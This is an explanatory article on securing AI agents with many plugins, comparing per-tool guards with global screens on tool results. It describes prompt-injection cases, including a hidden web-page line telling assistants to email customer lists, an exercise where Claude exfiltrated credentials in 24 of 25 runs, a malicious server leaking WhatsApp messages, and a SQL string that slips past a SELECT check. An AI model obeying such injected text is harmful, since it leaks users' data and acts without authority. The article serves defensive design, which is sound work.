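# Inline guards and global result screening in AI agents with many plugins

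## What are inline guards and global screens, and where do they sit?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading their results and deciding what to do next. A tool can do nearly anything a program can, such as fetch a web page, send an email or run a command. Each new tool gives the agent another way to do damage, and many also give strangers another way to get text to the model. Builders put checks around tools for both reasons, and two kinds are common. An inline guard is a check built into or attached to one tool, and it runs only when the agent uses that tool. A global screen is one check on the results of all the tools that a builder routes through it. It runs after a tool finishes and before the model reads the result.

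What an inline guard or global screen can stop depends mostly on when it runs during a tool call and what information is available to it at that point.

### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces text, including requests to call a tool with certain arguments, for example to send an email. A separate program, the harness, picks up each request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. As Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* puts it, "The model never runs anything." Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing a harness and a model together. Protecting an agent also involves both, since most of the places where a check can go are outside the model.

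*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer to the user. A single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a bad result stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the harness condenses a long conversation to save space.

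Most tools come from outside the harness. A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools to a harness and runs them when the harness calls. A plugin is an installed package that gives an agent new tools, usually through a tool server. (Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, uses "plugin" for something else: a hook that a developer sets up once and that then runs on every agent and tool. "Runner-wide hook" is a safer name for that.)

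Harnesses and tool servers need a common format, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the main MCP development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP fixes how a server describes its tools, how a harness calls them and how results come back. It leaves the checking largely to whoever builds the harness and the server, and the Model Context Protocol architecture page makes the harness, which it calls the host, responsible for enforcing security policy.

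According to the Model Context Protocol overview, a local server typically serves one client over standard input and output, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, while a remote server uses HTTP, the protocol of the web, and typically serves many clients. The last component, the gateway, is a relay between the harness and its tool servers that can inspect, change or block traffic. Gateways suit remote servers well because their traffic already crosses a network. Since the July version, every HTTP request must carry the tool's name in a header, outside the body, and a gateway can allow or refuse calls based on that header alone. This is enough to decide whether an agent may send email at all, but the gateway still has to read the body to judge what an email or a fetched web page contains.

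### One tool call, from request to reading

Suppose an employee asks an assistant which customers' contracts expire this month, and the assistant has a tool for querying a customer database. Before any tool call, the harness gets the server's list of tools and puts their names, descriptions and argument formats into the prompt. The rest of the example follows the message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), with a gateway added.

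1. The model writes a request that names the tool and supplies its arguments, here a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. So far nothing outside the model has changed.
2. The harness receives the request. A check can run here, before anything leaves the harness: either the builder's own code or a question to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a hook for this purpose, which Anthropic describes as running after the model has created the arguments and before the harness processes the call. Asking the user tends to wear thin. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that the more prompts people saw the less attention they paid to each.
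3. The harness sends the call to the server. If a gateway stands in between, it can refuse the call or change it.
4. The server receives the call and can check it before acting. This is the usual home of an inline guard.
5. The tool runs. A query that only reads data changes nothing, but an email tool sends the email at this moment. Such a change in the world is a side effect, and blocking the result afterwards does not undo it.
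6. The server packs the outcome into a result. An inline guard can act here as well, by masking a column of phone numbers, say.
7. The result travels back to the harness, again through the gateway if there is one. A global screen sits on this stretch, in the gateway or in the harness. Claude Code has a hook here too, and Anthropic lists it among the events that occur on every tool call.
8. The harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Only now does the model read it.
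9. Somewhere along the way the harness, the gateway or the server has written a log entry, which a person or a program may inspect later.

Step 7 is complicated because a result may not be plain text. MCP also allows images, audio, structured data and links that the harness can fetch later, and a screen built for text needs some way to handle them all. Error messages are also outside text that the model reads, because the specification recommends that harnesses pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry.

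### Guard, screen and review

Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, sketches an inline guard for a query tool. The model sets the tool's arguments, and the developer sets a separate context that contains a policy. The policy allows the tool to run only SELECT statements, which read data without changing it, and to use only two named tables. When a call arrives, the tool identifies the tables the query would use. If any of them is not on the list, the tool does not run the query and returns an error that names the allowed tables. The code is conceptual, and the function that identifies the tables is a placeholder, but the approach carries over to real systems. A developer sets the limit in advance, and the tool checks each request against it before doing anything.

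A builder can also attach a guard from outside. The hook at step 2 is an inline guard if the builder sets it to fire for only one tool.

Claude Code's "auto mode" is an example of a global screen in a shipped product. Anthropic runs a probe, a detector for prompt injection, over tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. The probe covers file reads, web fetches, shell output and responses from external tools. According to the containment article, tool calls in Claude Code and in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, also pass through proxies that can inspect return values, using a classifier that can be a small, fast model. Such a screen applies the same test to a web page as to a spreadsheet, but it covers only the results routed to it, which in many deployments will not be all of them.

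After-the-fact review means inspecting logs after the model has read a result and acted on it. Cowork supports this by letting company administrators retrieve event logs, but Anthropic concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring".

The term "post-hoc" causes a good deal of confusion because it fits both global screens and log reviews. A global screen runs after the tool returns a result but before the model reads it, while a log review runs after everything else. A vendor who promises "post-hoc checks on all tool results" may therefore be selling either protection or a record. "Post-hoc" is best replaced with "global screen" or "after-the-fact review", which make the difference clear.

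The security guidance on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) site covers all three kinds of check, but it requires some and only recommends others. Servers "must" validate all tool inputs, implement access controls and sanitize outputs. Clients (the harness side) "should" validate results before passing them to the model, and "should" log tool usage for audit. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a harness can conform to MCP without a global screen. The "must" on servers is a requirement, but the protocol cannot make a careless author write a good guard, and a harness has no general way to tell from outside whether a server validates anything.

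### Prompt injection and the four harms

Global screens exist mostly to catch prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model takes as an instruction, although the user did not give it. For example, an assistant might fetch a supplier's web page to look up a price. Someone has added a line to the page, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to look up the customer list and email it to a certain address. The harness appends the page to the prompt. The model now has the user's request and the stranger's line in the same context, and it may act on both.

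This can work even if the tool isn't faulty. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README file, the introductory page of a project, straight into the model's context. Auditing the connector doesn't cover the data that will come through it.

Models have become much better at ignoring such text. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports an attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim) of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, which it has since replaced. After 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to the model's responses, the rate was around 5–6%. These are Anthropic's own figures for its own model, and an attacker who can easily retry, as anyone who controls a web page can, could still succeed.

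Injected text is one of four harms that a check on tools might be meant to prevent:

- Hostile instructions in a result, like the hidden line on the supplier's page.
- Private data leaving, as when customer records go out in an email or inside a web address the agent fetches.
- A harmful action, such as deleting files, changing records or spending money without authority.
- Prohibited content, meaning material that the operator does not allow the agent to take in or pass on, whether for legal reasons or to protect the company's name.

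The first item, injection through tools, differs from the rest in that Google classifies it as a source of risk and reserves its risk categories for the possible consequences, such as damaging commands, leaked personal data and harmful content. That is strictly correct, since a hostile line on a web page does nothing until a model acts on it. Injection is on the list because it is what a result screen can find, and removing it prevents whatever would have followed.

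The other three harms can happen without any injected text. A model can misread a request and delete the wrong folder. A user can also pass along an attacker's instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt. Buried among its routine setup steps was a request to read stored cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. The employee pasted it in, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic calls this direct prompt injection because the instruction came from the user. A screen on tool results would not have stopped it, because those results contained nothing hostile.

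### An office assistant with five plugins

An office assistant with five plugins can illustrate the trade-offs. It has a web fetcher, an email plugin that reads the inbox and sends mail, a customer database, a document store for company files, and a shell that runs commands on the employee's computer. The first three use remote servers, and a gateway screens each of their results before it reaches the harness. The document store and the shell run locally, and their results go straight to the harness. Two of the servers also have their own guards. The database server follows Google's pattern and allows queries on only two tables, and the email server sends mail only to approved recipients.

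| Plugin | Where it runs | Inline guard | Gateway screens its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetcher | Remote | None | Yes |
| Email | Remote | Approved recipients only | Yes |
| Customer database | Remote | Two tables only | Yes |
| Document store | Local | None | No |
| Command shell | Local | None | No |

The employee's question about expiring contracts goes through both kinds of check. The database server checks the query against its two tables before running it, and the gateway screens the rows that come back. If the employee instead asks for a summary of a contract in the document store, the contract's text reaches the model unchecked, even if an outsider wrote it.

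A builder who adds plugins one at a time can end up with this arrangement without planning it, because the tools have different authors. The company may have written the database server itself, in which case it can add the two-table rule there in a few lines of code. But the web fetcher belongs to another firm. The builder cannot edit its code, and Anthropic warns that remote tools in general can change their behaviour at any time after approval. The harness may not fill the gap either. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files and networks a program can reach) applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers are responsible for their own guardrails. A builder who cannot vouch for every author's guardrails has good reason to add one screen that does not depend on them. The rules also need different information. Enforcing the two-table rule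 requires the list of tables and a way to work out what a query touches, and the database server has both. Checking for hidden instructions requires only the text, and writing that check separately for every plugin would mean maintaining five versions, some of them in code the builder does not own. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* (2026) argues from a system architecture perspective that a gateway is not enough by itself, and that enforcement belongs at the earliest point a builder can trust. That point is the database server for the two-table rule, and probably the gateway for a stranger's web page, since the builder controls neither the page nor the program that fetches it.

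## What can a check inside a tool do that a global one cannot?

A check inside a tool can refuse a request before the tool acts on it, and can base the refusal on facts that only the tool has. In the office assistant, the email server compares each recipient with its approved list and, if there is no match, returns an error instead of sending the email. The gateway's screen runs after the tool, when the email has already gone and only a confirmation is left to inspect.

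The drawback is that an inline guard depends on whoever writes and runs the tool server, and it has only that server's information.

### What the guard has to work with

Under MCP, every tool has a schema that lists its arguments and their types, so a request reaches the server in a fixed form. The email guard, for example, receives a field called "recipient" and can compare it with a list. A screen on results often receives free text and has to identify the subject of the text before applying a rule.

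The server also holds the data that a request refers to. Suppose the email plugin lets the model write a draft and send it later by number. The request to send contains only the number, say 4471, but the email server can look up draft 4471 and find the recipient.

The server can also check who is making the call. Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance calls identifiers such as draft numbers "handles" and advises servers to check the caller's authorization against the handle on every call. Otherwise, anyone who guessed a colleague's draft number could send the draft. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, gives the same advice about ownership in general. It also wants limits enforced somewhere the builder controls, so that they don't depend on the agent behaving well.

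A guard can return its refusal to the model as an ordinary tool error, so an honest mistake takes little more than a second attempt to fix. But a model acting on injected text can also read the reason and try again, so the guard must enforce the rule on every attempt. MCP also requires servers to limit the rate of calls.

### Two queries through Google's guard

The query guard in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) works because the model writes only the query, while the developer's policy, which lists the allowed tables, is stored in what Google calls the Tool Context. A hostile line on a web page can change the query by influencing the model, but it can't add a table to the list unless something the model controls can write to where the policy is stored.

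Say the office assistant's two allowed tables are `customers` and `contracts`. The employee asks which contracts expire this month, and the model writes this query:

`SELECT customer, end_date FROM contracts WHERE end_date BETWEEN '2026-10-01' AND '2026-10-31'`

The tool first passes the query to a function that works out which tables the query would touch. The function returns `contracts`, which is on the list. The tool then strips leading spaces, converts the text to capitals and checks that it begins with SELECT. It does, so the tool runs the query.

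Now suppose a line in an email misleads the model into writing `SELECT name, salary FROM payroll`. The function returns `payroll`, which is not on the list, so the tool doesn't run the query. It returns an error stating that the query targets unauthorized tables and that the allowed ones are `customers` and `contracts`. A global screen could have acted only after the salaries had left the database, and it would have had to recognise a column of numbers as salaries.

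The SELECT check is much weaker than the table check because it tests only whether the query begins with SELECT. The query `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM contracts` touches only an allowed table and begins with SELECT, so it passes both checks. A database that accepts several statements at once would then delete every contract. The SELECT check also rejects some harmless queries, since long read-only queries often begin with WITH.

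Google's example doesn't show how to find the tables, but Google's *bigquery-execute-sql* documents a working tool for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The developer can restrict the tool to certain datasets, which are groups of tables. The tool then does a dry run of each query, analysing it without executing it, and rejects any that would reach a table outside those datasets. It also rejects statements whose tables it can't determine in advance, such as EXECUTE IMMEDIATE, which runs SQL that a program may have assembled at run time. Rejecting these statements blocks some legitimate work, but a guard that allowed whatever it couldn't analyse would be easy to get around.

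A stricter design needs no analysis. Google's *bigquery-sql* tool runs a single SQL statement that the developer wrote beforehand, and the model supplies only the parameters, which for the question about contracts would be a month. The model can't use it to query payroll, but it also can't answer questions that the developer didn't foresee.

### A read-only identity beneath the guard

Since a guard's code can have holes like the one in the SELECT check, a builder should also limit what the tool can do when the guard fails. The tool logs in to the database under an identity whose permissions the database enforces. If that identity may only read, then according to Google's documentation the tool can't write "no matter what the model decides". The database rejects the query with the hidden DELETE even though the guard let it through. Anthropic likewise considers an agent with read-only database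 access suitable for far wider use than one that can write to live systems.

The read-only identity is the more dependable of the two, but Google describes identity controls as coarse, and the payroll query shows why. If the tool logs in as the employee, the agent can do only what that employee could do, but the database will still answer the payroll query for someone in finance who may read payroll. The two-table rule blocks the query because this assistant doesn't need payroll data, whoever is using it. The other common arrangement gives the agent its own identity. Every employee then gets the same access through it, and the database attributes every action to the agent unless the developer keeps separate logs. A company could, and probably should, build the two-table rule into the agent's own identity by granting it access to only those two tables, but limits that vary with the task or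 the user still need a guard.

Even a "read-only" tool can have side effects. Google's hosted MCP server for BigQuery has a tool called `execute_sql`. In a copy dated 6 February 2026, Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* says the tool accepts only SELECT statements but warns that these can still have side effects, because a SELECT can call remote functions or user-written Python functions. An identity meant to be harmless must therefore lack permission to call such functions as well as permission to write.

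Another option is to separate reading from writing. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub runs the MCP server for its agent workflows in read-only mode and sends every write through a separate job with its own permissions.

### Checks in front of the tool

A builder who can't edit a tool can put a check in front of it. ADK's "Before Tool Callback" is a function that runs before a call and receives the tool's name, the arguments and the agent's stored state. In Google's example, the callback compares a user ID in the arguments with the ID stored for the session and blocks the call if they differ.

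Google cautions that checking parameters in a callback may not work for every tool, because the parameters don't always show the information needed to enforce a rule. When the agent asks to send draft 4471, for example, the callback receives only that number, so it has no recipient to compare with the approved list. It could ask the email server for the draft first, but the builder would then be rebuilding part of the email tool, and someone could edit the draft after the check but before it is sent. Such cases are likely to be common, because MCP guidance recommends protecting servers with handles that reveal nothing about what they refer to, so that nobody can guess them.

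*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, gives a subtler example. A mathematics tool accepts a formula and a "context" parameter. An attacker manipulates that parameter so that the tool reads or writes files, while the formula and the answer both look valid. Every argument is visible, but a check has no basis for flagging the call unless it includes information about what the parameter does in that tool.

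A check in front of the tool has information that the tool lacks about what the agent is trying to do. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 580 scenarios with simulated tool responses. Its three rule-based checks ran before each tool call and received the agent's plan along with the proposed call. They looked for invalid arguments, required tools the agent had skipped, and redundant calls. The checks recovered 19.9% of failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

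That is a good result for simple rules, though about four in five failures remained. Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. Among the stronger models, 52–57% of failures came from leaving out a required tool call, which no inline guard could catch because it runs only when the agent uses the tool. Only the check on arguments could move inside a tool, so the 19.9% doesn't measure how well inline guards work.

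### Who writes the guard, and who can change it

A tool has an inline guard only if someone built one. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with authentication often don't distinguish between permission to read and permission to delete. Without authentication, the server can't check who is making a request. Even a well-made tool may come with its guard switched off. For example, *bigquery-execute-sql* accepts any valid query until the developer sets the dataset restriction.

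A hostile server is worse, because its author does not want to police it. NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted server for WhatsApp, the messaging service. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the harness into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. The server offered a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use. MCP lets servers attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only", but requires harnesses to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

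The demonstration also shows why a single approval at installation isn't enough. How long an approval remains valid depends on where the server runs. Anthropic points out that a builder can read a local tool's code and pin its version so that it doesn't change without the builder's consent. The operator of a remote server can replace the code at any time, and the builder may not notice. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises builders to treat any others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. The NSA prefers local servers for private data. However, a pinned version keeps its security holes until someone updates it.

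Servers also change for legitimate reasons. In February 2026, `execute_sql` on Google's hosted server accepted only SELECT statements. By 15 May, according to Google Cloud, a tool with the same name at the same address could run any query that BigQuery supports, including INSERT and DELETE. A September copy of Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists a separate `execute_sql_readonly` and recommends using it where possible. Its examples for `execute_sql` include DROP TABLE, which removes a whole table.

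Google documented all of this openly, but a builder who approved `execute_sql` in February because of its SELECT rule had lost that rule by mid-May without changing anything. The tool's arguments and hints were the same in both versions, and the hints had marked it as potentially destructive from the start. The change showed in the description and in a new result field that counts the rows a statement affected. A read-only database identity would have kept blocking the writes.

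### Wrapping a server from outside

A builder who can't edit or can't trust a server can use a wrapper, a program that sits between the harness and that server and passes messages between them. The security firm Trail of Bits released one called mcp-context-protector in beta in July 2025. The firm's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) says it was designed to stop "line jumping", an attack that puts hostile instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the descriptions before it calls any tool, so the attack can work even if the agent never uses the tool.

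The wrapper blocks a new server completely until the user approves its instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions on the command line, then stores the approved text. If a tool's description or parameters later change, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. These checks would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration and the change to `execute_sql`, but they would not catch a server that kept its description and changed what its code does.

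The wrapper can also scan each result for injected instructions, using a detector such as Meta's LlamaFirewall. If the detector raises an alarm, the wrapper quarantines the result and sends the harness an error message. The user can then inspect the result and release it if the alarm was false.

Trail of Bits concedes that frequent server changes will tire users, who may start to miss signs of malice or drop the wrapper. This seems likely, since Claude Code's users paid less attention the more permission prompts they saw. For servers that change often, the firm suggests that security engineers review the changes centrally. mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a comment on the release, objects that developers have to set up their servers through the wrapper instead of the environment they already use, and so can't use plugin stores. This affects safety as well as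 convenience, because a plugin installed straight from a store never passes through the wrapper. mbgsec also doubts that builders can chain several gateways, and expects them to choose one that offers caching and monitoring over one that offers only security.

A wrapper can't fully replace a missing guard either. It has access to one server's messages but not that server's data, so it is no better than a callback at finding out who will receive draft 4471. In the office assistant, a wrapper suits the web fetcher, which belongs to another firm, but the approved-recipient rule should stay in the email server.

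### Ten servers, ten versions of one rule

If each server has its own guard, a company with ten servers may have ten versions of the same rule. Even a careful author can let copies drift apart, as Google's query guard happens to show. Google prints the guard in four programming languages, and the four copies don't behave the same way:

- The Python copy treats a missing table list as an empty one and refuses every query that touches a table.
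- The Go copy skips the table check if the list is missing, so a query can reach any table.
- The TypeScript copy refuses when it should, but a typing slip makes its error message show the word "allowed" in curly brackets where the table names should be.
- The Java copy has the SELECT rule backwards. It restricts queries to SELECT when the policy's `select_only` setting is off, and lifts the restriction when the setting is on.

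These are illustrations, and the Java one wouldn't compile as printed, so they aren't evidence of faults in Google's products. But the four copies of this short rule differ even though they are on one page from one company, and ten servers from ten authors will probably differ more. A test with a complete policy and a permitted SELECT query wouldn't reveal the faults in the Go or Java logic. The tester would have to remove the table list or try a DELETE.

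Products can also differ in their defaults. One version of Google's *bigquery-execute-sql* has a write setting that allows every kind of statement by default. ADK's own BigQuery tools have a similar setting that blocks writes by default, and the sample code in Google's *BigQuery tool for ADK* explicitly sets it to "blocked". A developer who switches from the ADK tools to that version of *bigquery-execute-sql* and keeps the defaults goes from a tool that can't write to one that can.

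Developers can avoid repeating a rule by writing it once. Google suggests using callbacks to build a common library of tool policies, and recommends a runner-wide hook for rules that apply to every agent. Google Cloud also promotes the MCP Toolbox for Databases, a tool server that several agents can share, so developers can change a tool's logic once instead of changing each agent.

A library of callbacks can enforce only what is visible in the parameters, and a shared server covers only the tools that a company moves onto it. A mistake in shared code also reaches every agent at once, although the company has only one copy to test and fix. For a rule like the two-table limit, one well-tested copy is almost certainly better than ten separate ones.

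### What the other tools returned

Even a perfect guard is confined to its own server. Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The conversation stays with the harness because otherwise the firm behind the web fetcher would also receive the company's customer records.

The email guard therefore receives the recipient and text of an email but has no record of where the text came from. Suppose the model copies forty rows from the customer database into an email to an approved supplier. The database guard allows the query because the table is on its list, and the email guard then lets the email through because the supplier is approved.

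A server could get around this by asking the model to pass along the conversation. Trail of Bits notes that malicious servers can already steal conversation histories this way, and advises against building a security control on the same trick. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck component reads an agent's whole message history for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's goal. The Trail of Bits wrapper can't use it, because the wrapper is an MCP server and never receives the history. Builders who want that kind of check have to put it in the application that runs the agent.

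## What can one screen over all results do, and what does it fail to see?

A single screen can check the results of many tools for hostile text, including tools with no guard of their own. It checks only the returned text, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on facts inside a tool. Hostile results are probably rare in most offices. If so, most of the screen's alarms will be false unless its false-alarm rate is well below 1%.

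### From returned result to verdict

Suppose the office assistant fetches a supplier's long web page, and the hidden line addressed to AI assistants is near the bottom. The gateway's screen processes the page in five steps.

1. The screen receives the result and holds it back from the harness until it has a verdict. This delays every call a little, a cost that Anthropic accepts in its own products.
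2. It extracts the text. An MCP result is a structured message, so the screen has to find the parts that a model will read and pass those to a detector.
3. It splits anything too long for the detector, which is usually a small language model with a fixed window. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors whose windows ranged from 512 to 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words. The smallest of these holds perhaps 400 English words.
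4. It scores each piece, typically from 0 to 1, and takes the highest score as the score of the whole result.
5. It compares that score with a threshold. It then passes the result, masks part of it, replaces it with an error message or stops the task.

Liu ran each detector as its documentation describes, which for most of them meant cutting off long inputs. On the supplier's page, such a detector would process only the opening paragraphs and miss the hidden line. Splitting the page into pieces and scoring each one fixes this, and overlapping the pieces makes it less likely that a boundary cuts the line in two. But every piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean pieces and its errors are independent, it has about a 2% chance of flagging a clean page of twenty pieces.

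Masking suits phone numbers and card numbers because a program can find the exact characters to cover. It suits injected instructions less well, because a detector that gives one score for a whole piece of text can't show which sentence to remove. The screen then has to drop that piece or the entire result. Replacing the result with an error lets the agent carry on with other sources, whereas stopping the task is safer but more annoying. The "Gemini as a Judge" hook that Google describes stops the task, and the agent gives the user a fixed apology if the judging model classifies the content as unsafe.

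### What LiteLLM scans

LiteLLM, a gateway for model and tool traffic, describes a screen of this kind in its *MCP Guardrails* documentation. A builder attaches a detector in `post_mcp_call` mode, and the gateway then scans every text block and every string value in a result's structured data. When the detector flags text for masking, LiteLLM rewrites it in place. It can't rewrite field names or non-string values, such as a phone number stored as a number, so it blocks the result if one of those needs masking.

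When a guardrail blocks content, the model by default receives a tool error instead and can continue. Since version 1.110.0, a builder can make the whole request fail when a guardrail blocks a tool that LiteLLM runs for the model.

The documentation doesn't mention images, audio, resource links or embedded resources. *turbomcp-protocol 3.0.9*, a programming library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lists all four as content blocks. The MCP schema represents an image as encoded data, so a text detector would get a long run of letters and digits and none of the words in the picture. A resource link has a name and may have a title and a description, all ordinary text in which a server can write anything. The linked file arrives later, if the harness fetches it, and LiteLLM's page describes scans of tool calls and tool listings only.

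LiteLLM's code may still handle some of these types. A builder can check by setting a filter to block a harmless made-up word, putting that word in each type of content, and noting which results get through.

Two settings are worth testing in the same way. Tool calls that LiteLLM makes on a model's behalf don't inherit the guardrails chosen for the original request, so the builder has to set the screen to run by default. And if a custom guardrail doesn't support the chosen mode, LiteLLM skips it and starts anyway. The gateway then works normally, and the only sign that the screen is missing is an error in the startup log.

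LiteLLM can also scan tool descriptions, which, like results, reach the model. If a detector blocks a description, the gateway removes the tool from the list and rejects calls to it, even from a harness that already has the tool's name.

### One rule for every tool

Google recommends runner-wide hooks for general policies. These hooks can apply one screen to every tool, though some tools can still fall outside a framework's checks. According to ADK's *Plugins*, such a hook receives the result after a tool succeeds. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the result. Otherwise, the result goes through unchanged.

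The order of the hooks matters because, in Python, ADK runs them in the order listed and stops at the first one that returns a value. A hook that tidies up tool output by returning a new version would prevent a screen listed after it from running on that output. If the screen comes first, it gets every result, but a logging hook listed after it won't run on the results the screen changed, which are the ones an investigator would most want to read. ADK also skips the callback attached to the individual tool whenever a runner-wide hook returns a value. Masking one phone number could therefore switch off a local check on the same result, so a rule that must always run belongs inside the tool.

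You can't tell from a hook's name whether it screens tool results. Google's Gemini judge reads them, but Google's hook for redacting personal data runs before the tool call. ADK's list describes the ready-made Model Armor hook as screening user input and model output, with no mention of tool results.

A global screen also covers tools that the builder can't edit, such as the office assistant's web fetcher. Anthropic argues that builders should scan the results of any tool that uses the network, even a trusted one, as rigorously as they scan web pages. It also prefers live inspection to log review, because once a hostile result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized call.

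A single screen can also be updated in one place, which matters because detectors are changing quickly. The two with the best results on both of Liu's agent benchmarks came out in 2026. A company with one gateway can adopt a better detector by changing one setting, while a company with ten guarded servers would have to ask ten server authors to update theirs. But a threshold set too low on the single screen will interrupt work in every tool at once.

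### What the text leaves out

The customer database might flag customers whose addresses the company has promised to keep private. If the query didn't ask for the flag column, the address in the result looks like any other, and the screen has no basis for masking it. The database server could look up the flag before answering.

It can be just as hard for the screen to determine what a field means. In one of his tests, Liu planted instructions in the product names of a simulated online shop. In a marketplace, sellers write these names, even though they look like the shop's own data. The developer of a database server can find out which fields outsiders can write to, but the screen receives only a label and a string.

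Information about who sent the text is often missing too. The same request, "Please send the July invoices to our new accountant", is routine from the finance director and probably theft from a stranger with a similar address. Liu also tested general-purpose models as judges, and his prompt told them not to flag ordinary requests between people. Without an instruction like that, a judge would presumably flag many harmless emails, but with it, the stranger's email may pass.

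Sometimes only one part of a system can determine where something came from. For example, Anthropic needed to distinguish Cowork's own requests to its service from requests made with an attacker's key. It put the check inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code, because its servers couldn't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other program.

Servers also change content before returning it. The web fetcher might convert a page to Markdown, a plain format that drops colours, so the white-on-white line would look like any other paragraph. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *BrowseSafe++* that converting a page can remove or alter an injection. They tested the same injections in several formats, and their trained detector did better on the original HTML. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML, against 7.40% in Markdown. The lost visual cues may explain part of the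 gap, though the detector's training could also explain it.

A server that summarises results might rewrite an injected instruction as a statement that the supplier "asks customers to confirm their contact lists by email", which a detector would probably classify as a fact about the supplier. Anthropic raises a related worry about sub-agents, helper agents that do part of a task and report back. Their reports can keep raw hostile text away from the main agent, but if a harness treats reports as more trustworthy than ordinary tool results, an injection that survives in a report gains authority.

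A builder can pass some of the missing information to the screen if the detector can use it. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's comparison, accepts a label for a text's source. Labelling results as tool results instead of "other" cut its false alarm rate on the shop data from 85.6% to 4.4%. Liu then gave it the user's request as well, a use its developers don't document, and the false alarm rate on the same data rose to 69.7%.

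### Ten hostile results in ten thousand

In a hypothetical example, a screen checks 10,000 results, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 95% of hostile results and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Despite these seemingly good rates, it produces about 100 false alarms for every 9.5 correct ones.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile results caught | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Clean results flagged | about 100 | about 10 |
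| Share of alarms that are real | about 9% | about 49% |

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, in which π is the share of results that are hostile:

precision = (π × catch rate) ÷ (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. In the example, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% leaves precision at about 9%, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten raises it to 49%.

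It is hard to establish how rare hostile results are in practice, but Chen and colleagues' data collection gives a hint. They took roughly 603,000 web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year and its own classifier had flagged, then added a sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three large models vote on whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. Only 58,036 pages passed. At most about one in ten of the classifier's alarms was therefore real by this standard, even if it had flagged every page that passed. The classifier may have been deliberately sensitive, and the models may have voted wrongly on some pages, but the result is close to the made-up example.

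Abbasi and colleagues found much the same in after-the-fact review. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a random hijacked session above a random normal one about 88% of the time. With a threshold fixed in advance and 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Changing only the proportion of tricky but harmless sessions moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

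A false alarm in a log review takes up some of an analyst's time, but in a live screen it can stop the user's task. An early detector from the firm ProtectAI flagged 3.5% of the clean results in one of Liu's benchmarks, and would have interrupted 12.4% of the tasks because each task used several results. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. With a 1% false alarm rate and 100 results, a clean task has about a 63% chance of at least one interruption, again assuming independent errors.

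### How well detectors do on tool results

Liu's comparison is the most useful of these measurements for a screen on tools because it used tool results instead of prompts. It drew on two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, first on clean data and then with attack text planted in the data. He labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. This produced 585 clean and 432 injected results for AgentDojo, and 1,533 clean and 584 injected results for τ-bench.

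The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. For the catch rates, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of clean results. The false-alarm rates use the detectors' default thresholds and are based on results from runs with no attack anywhere in the data.

| Detector | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
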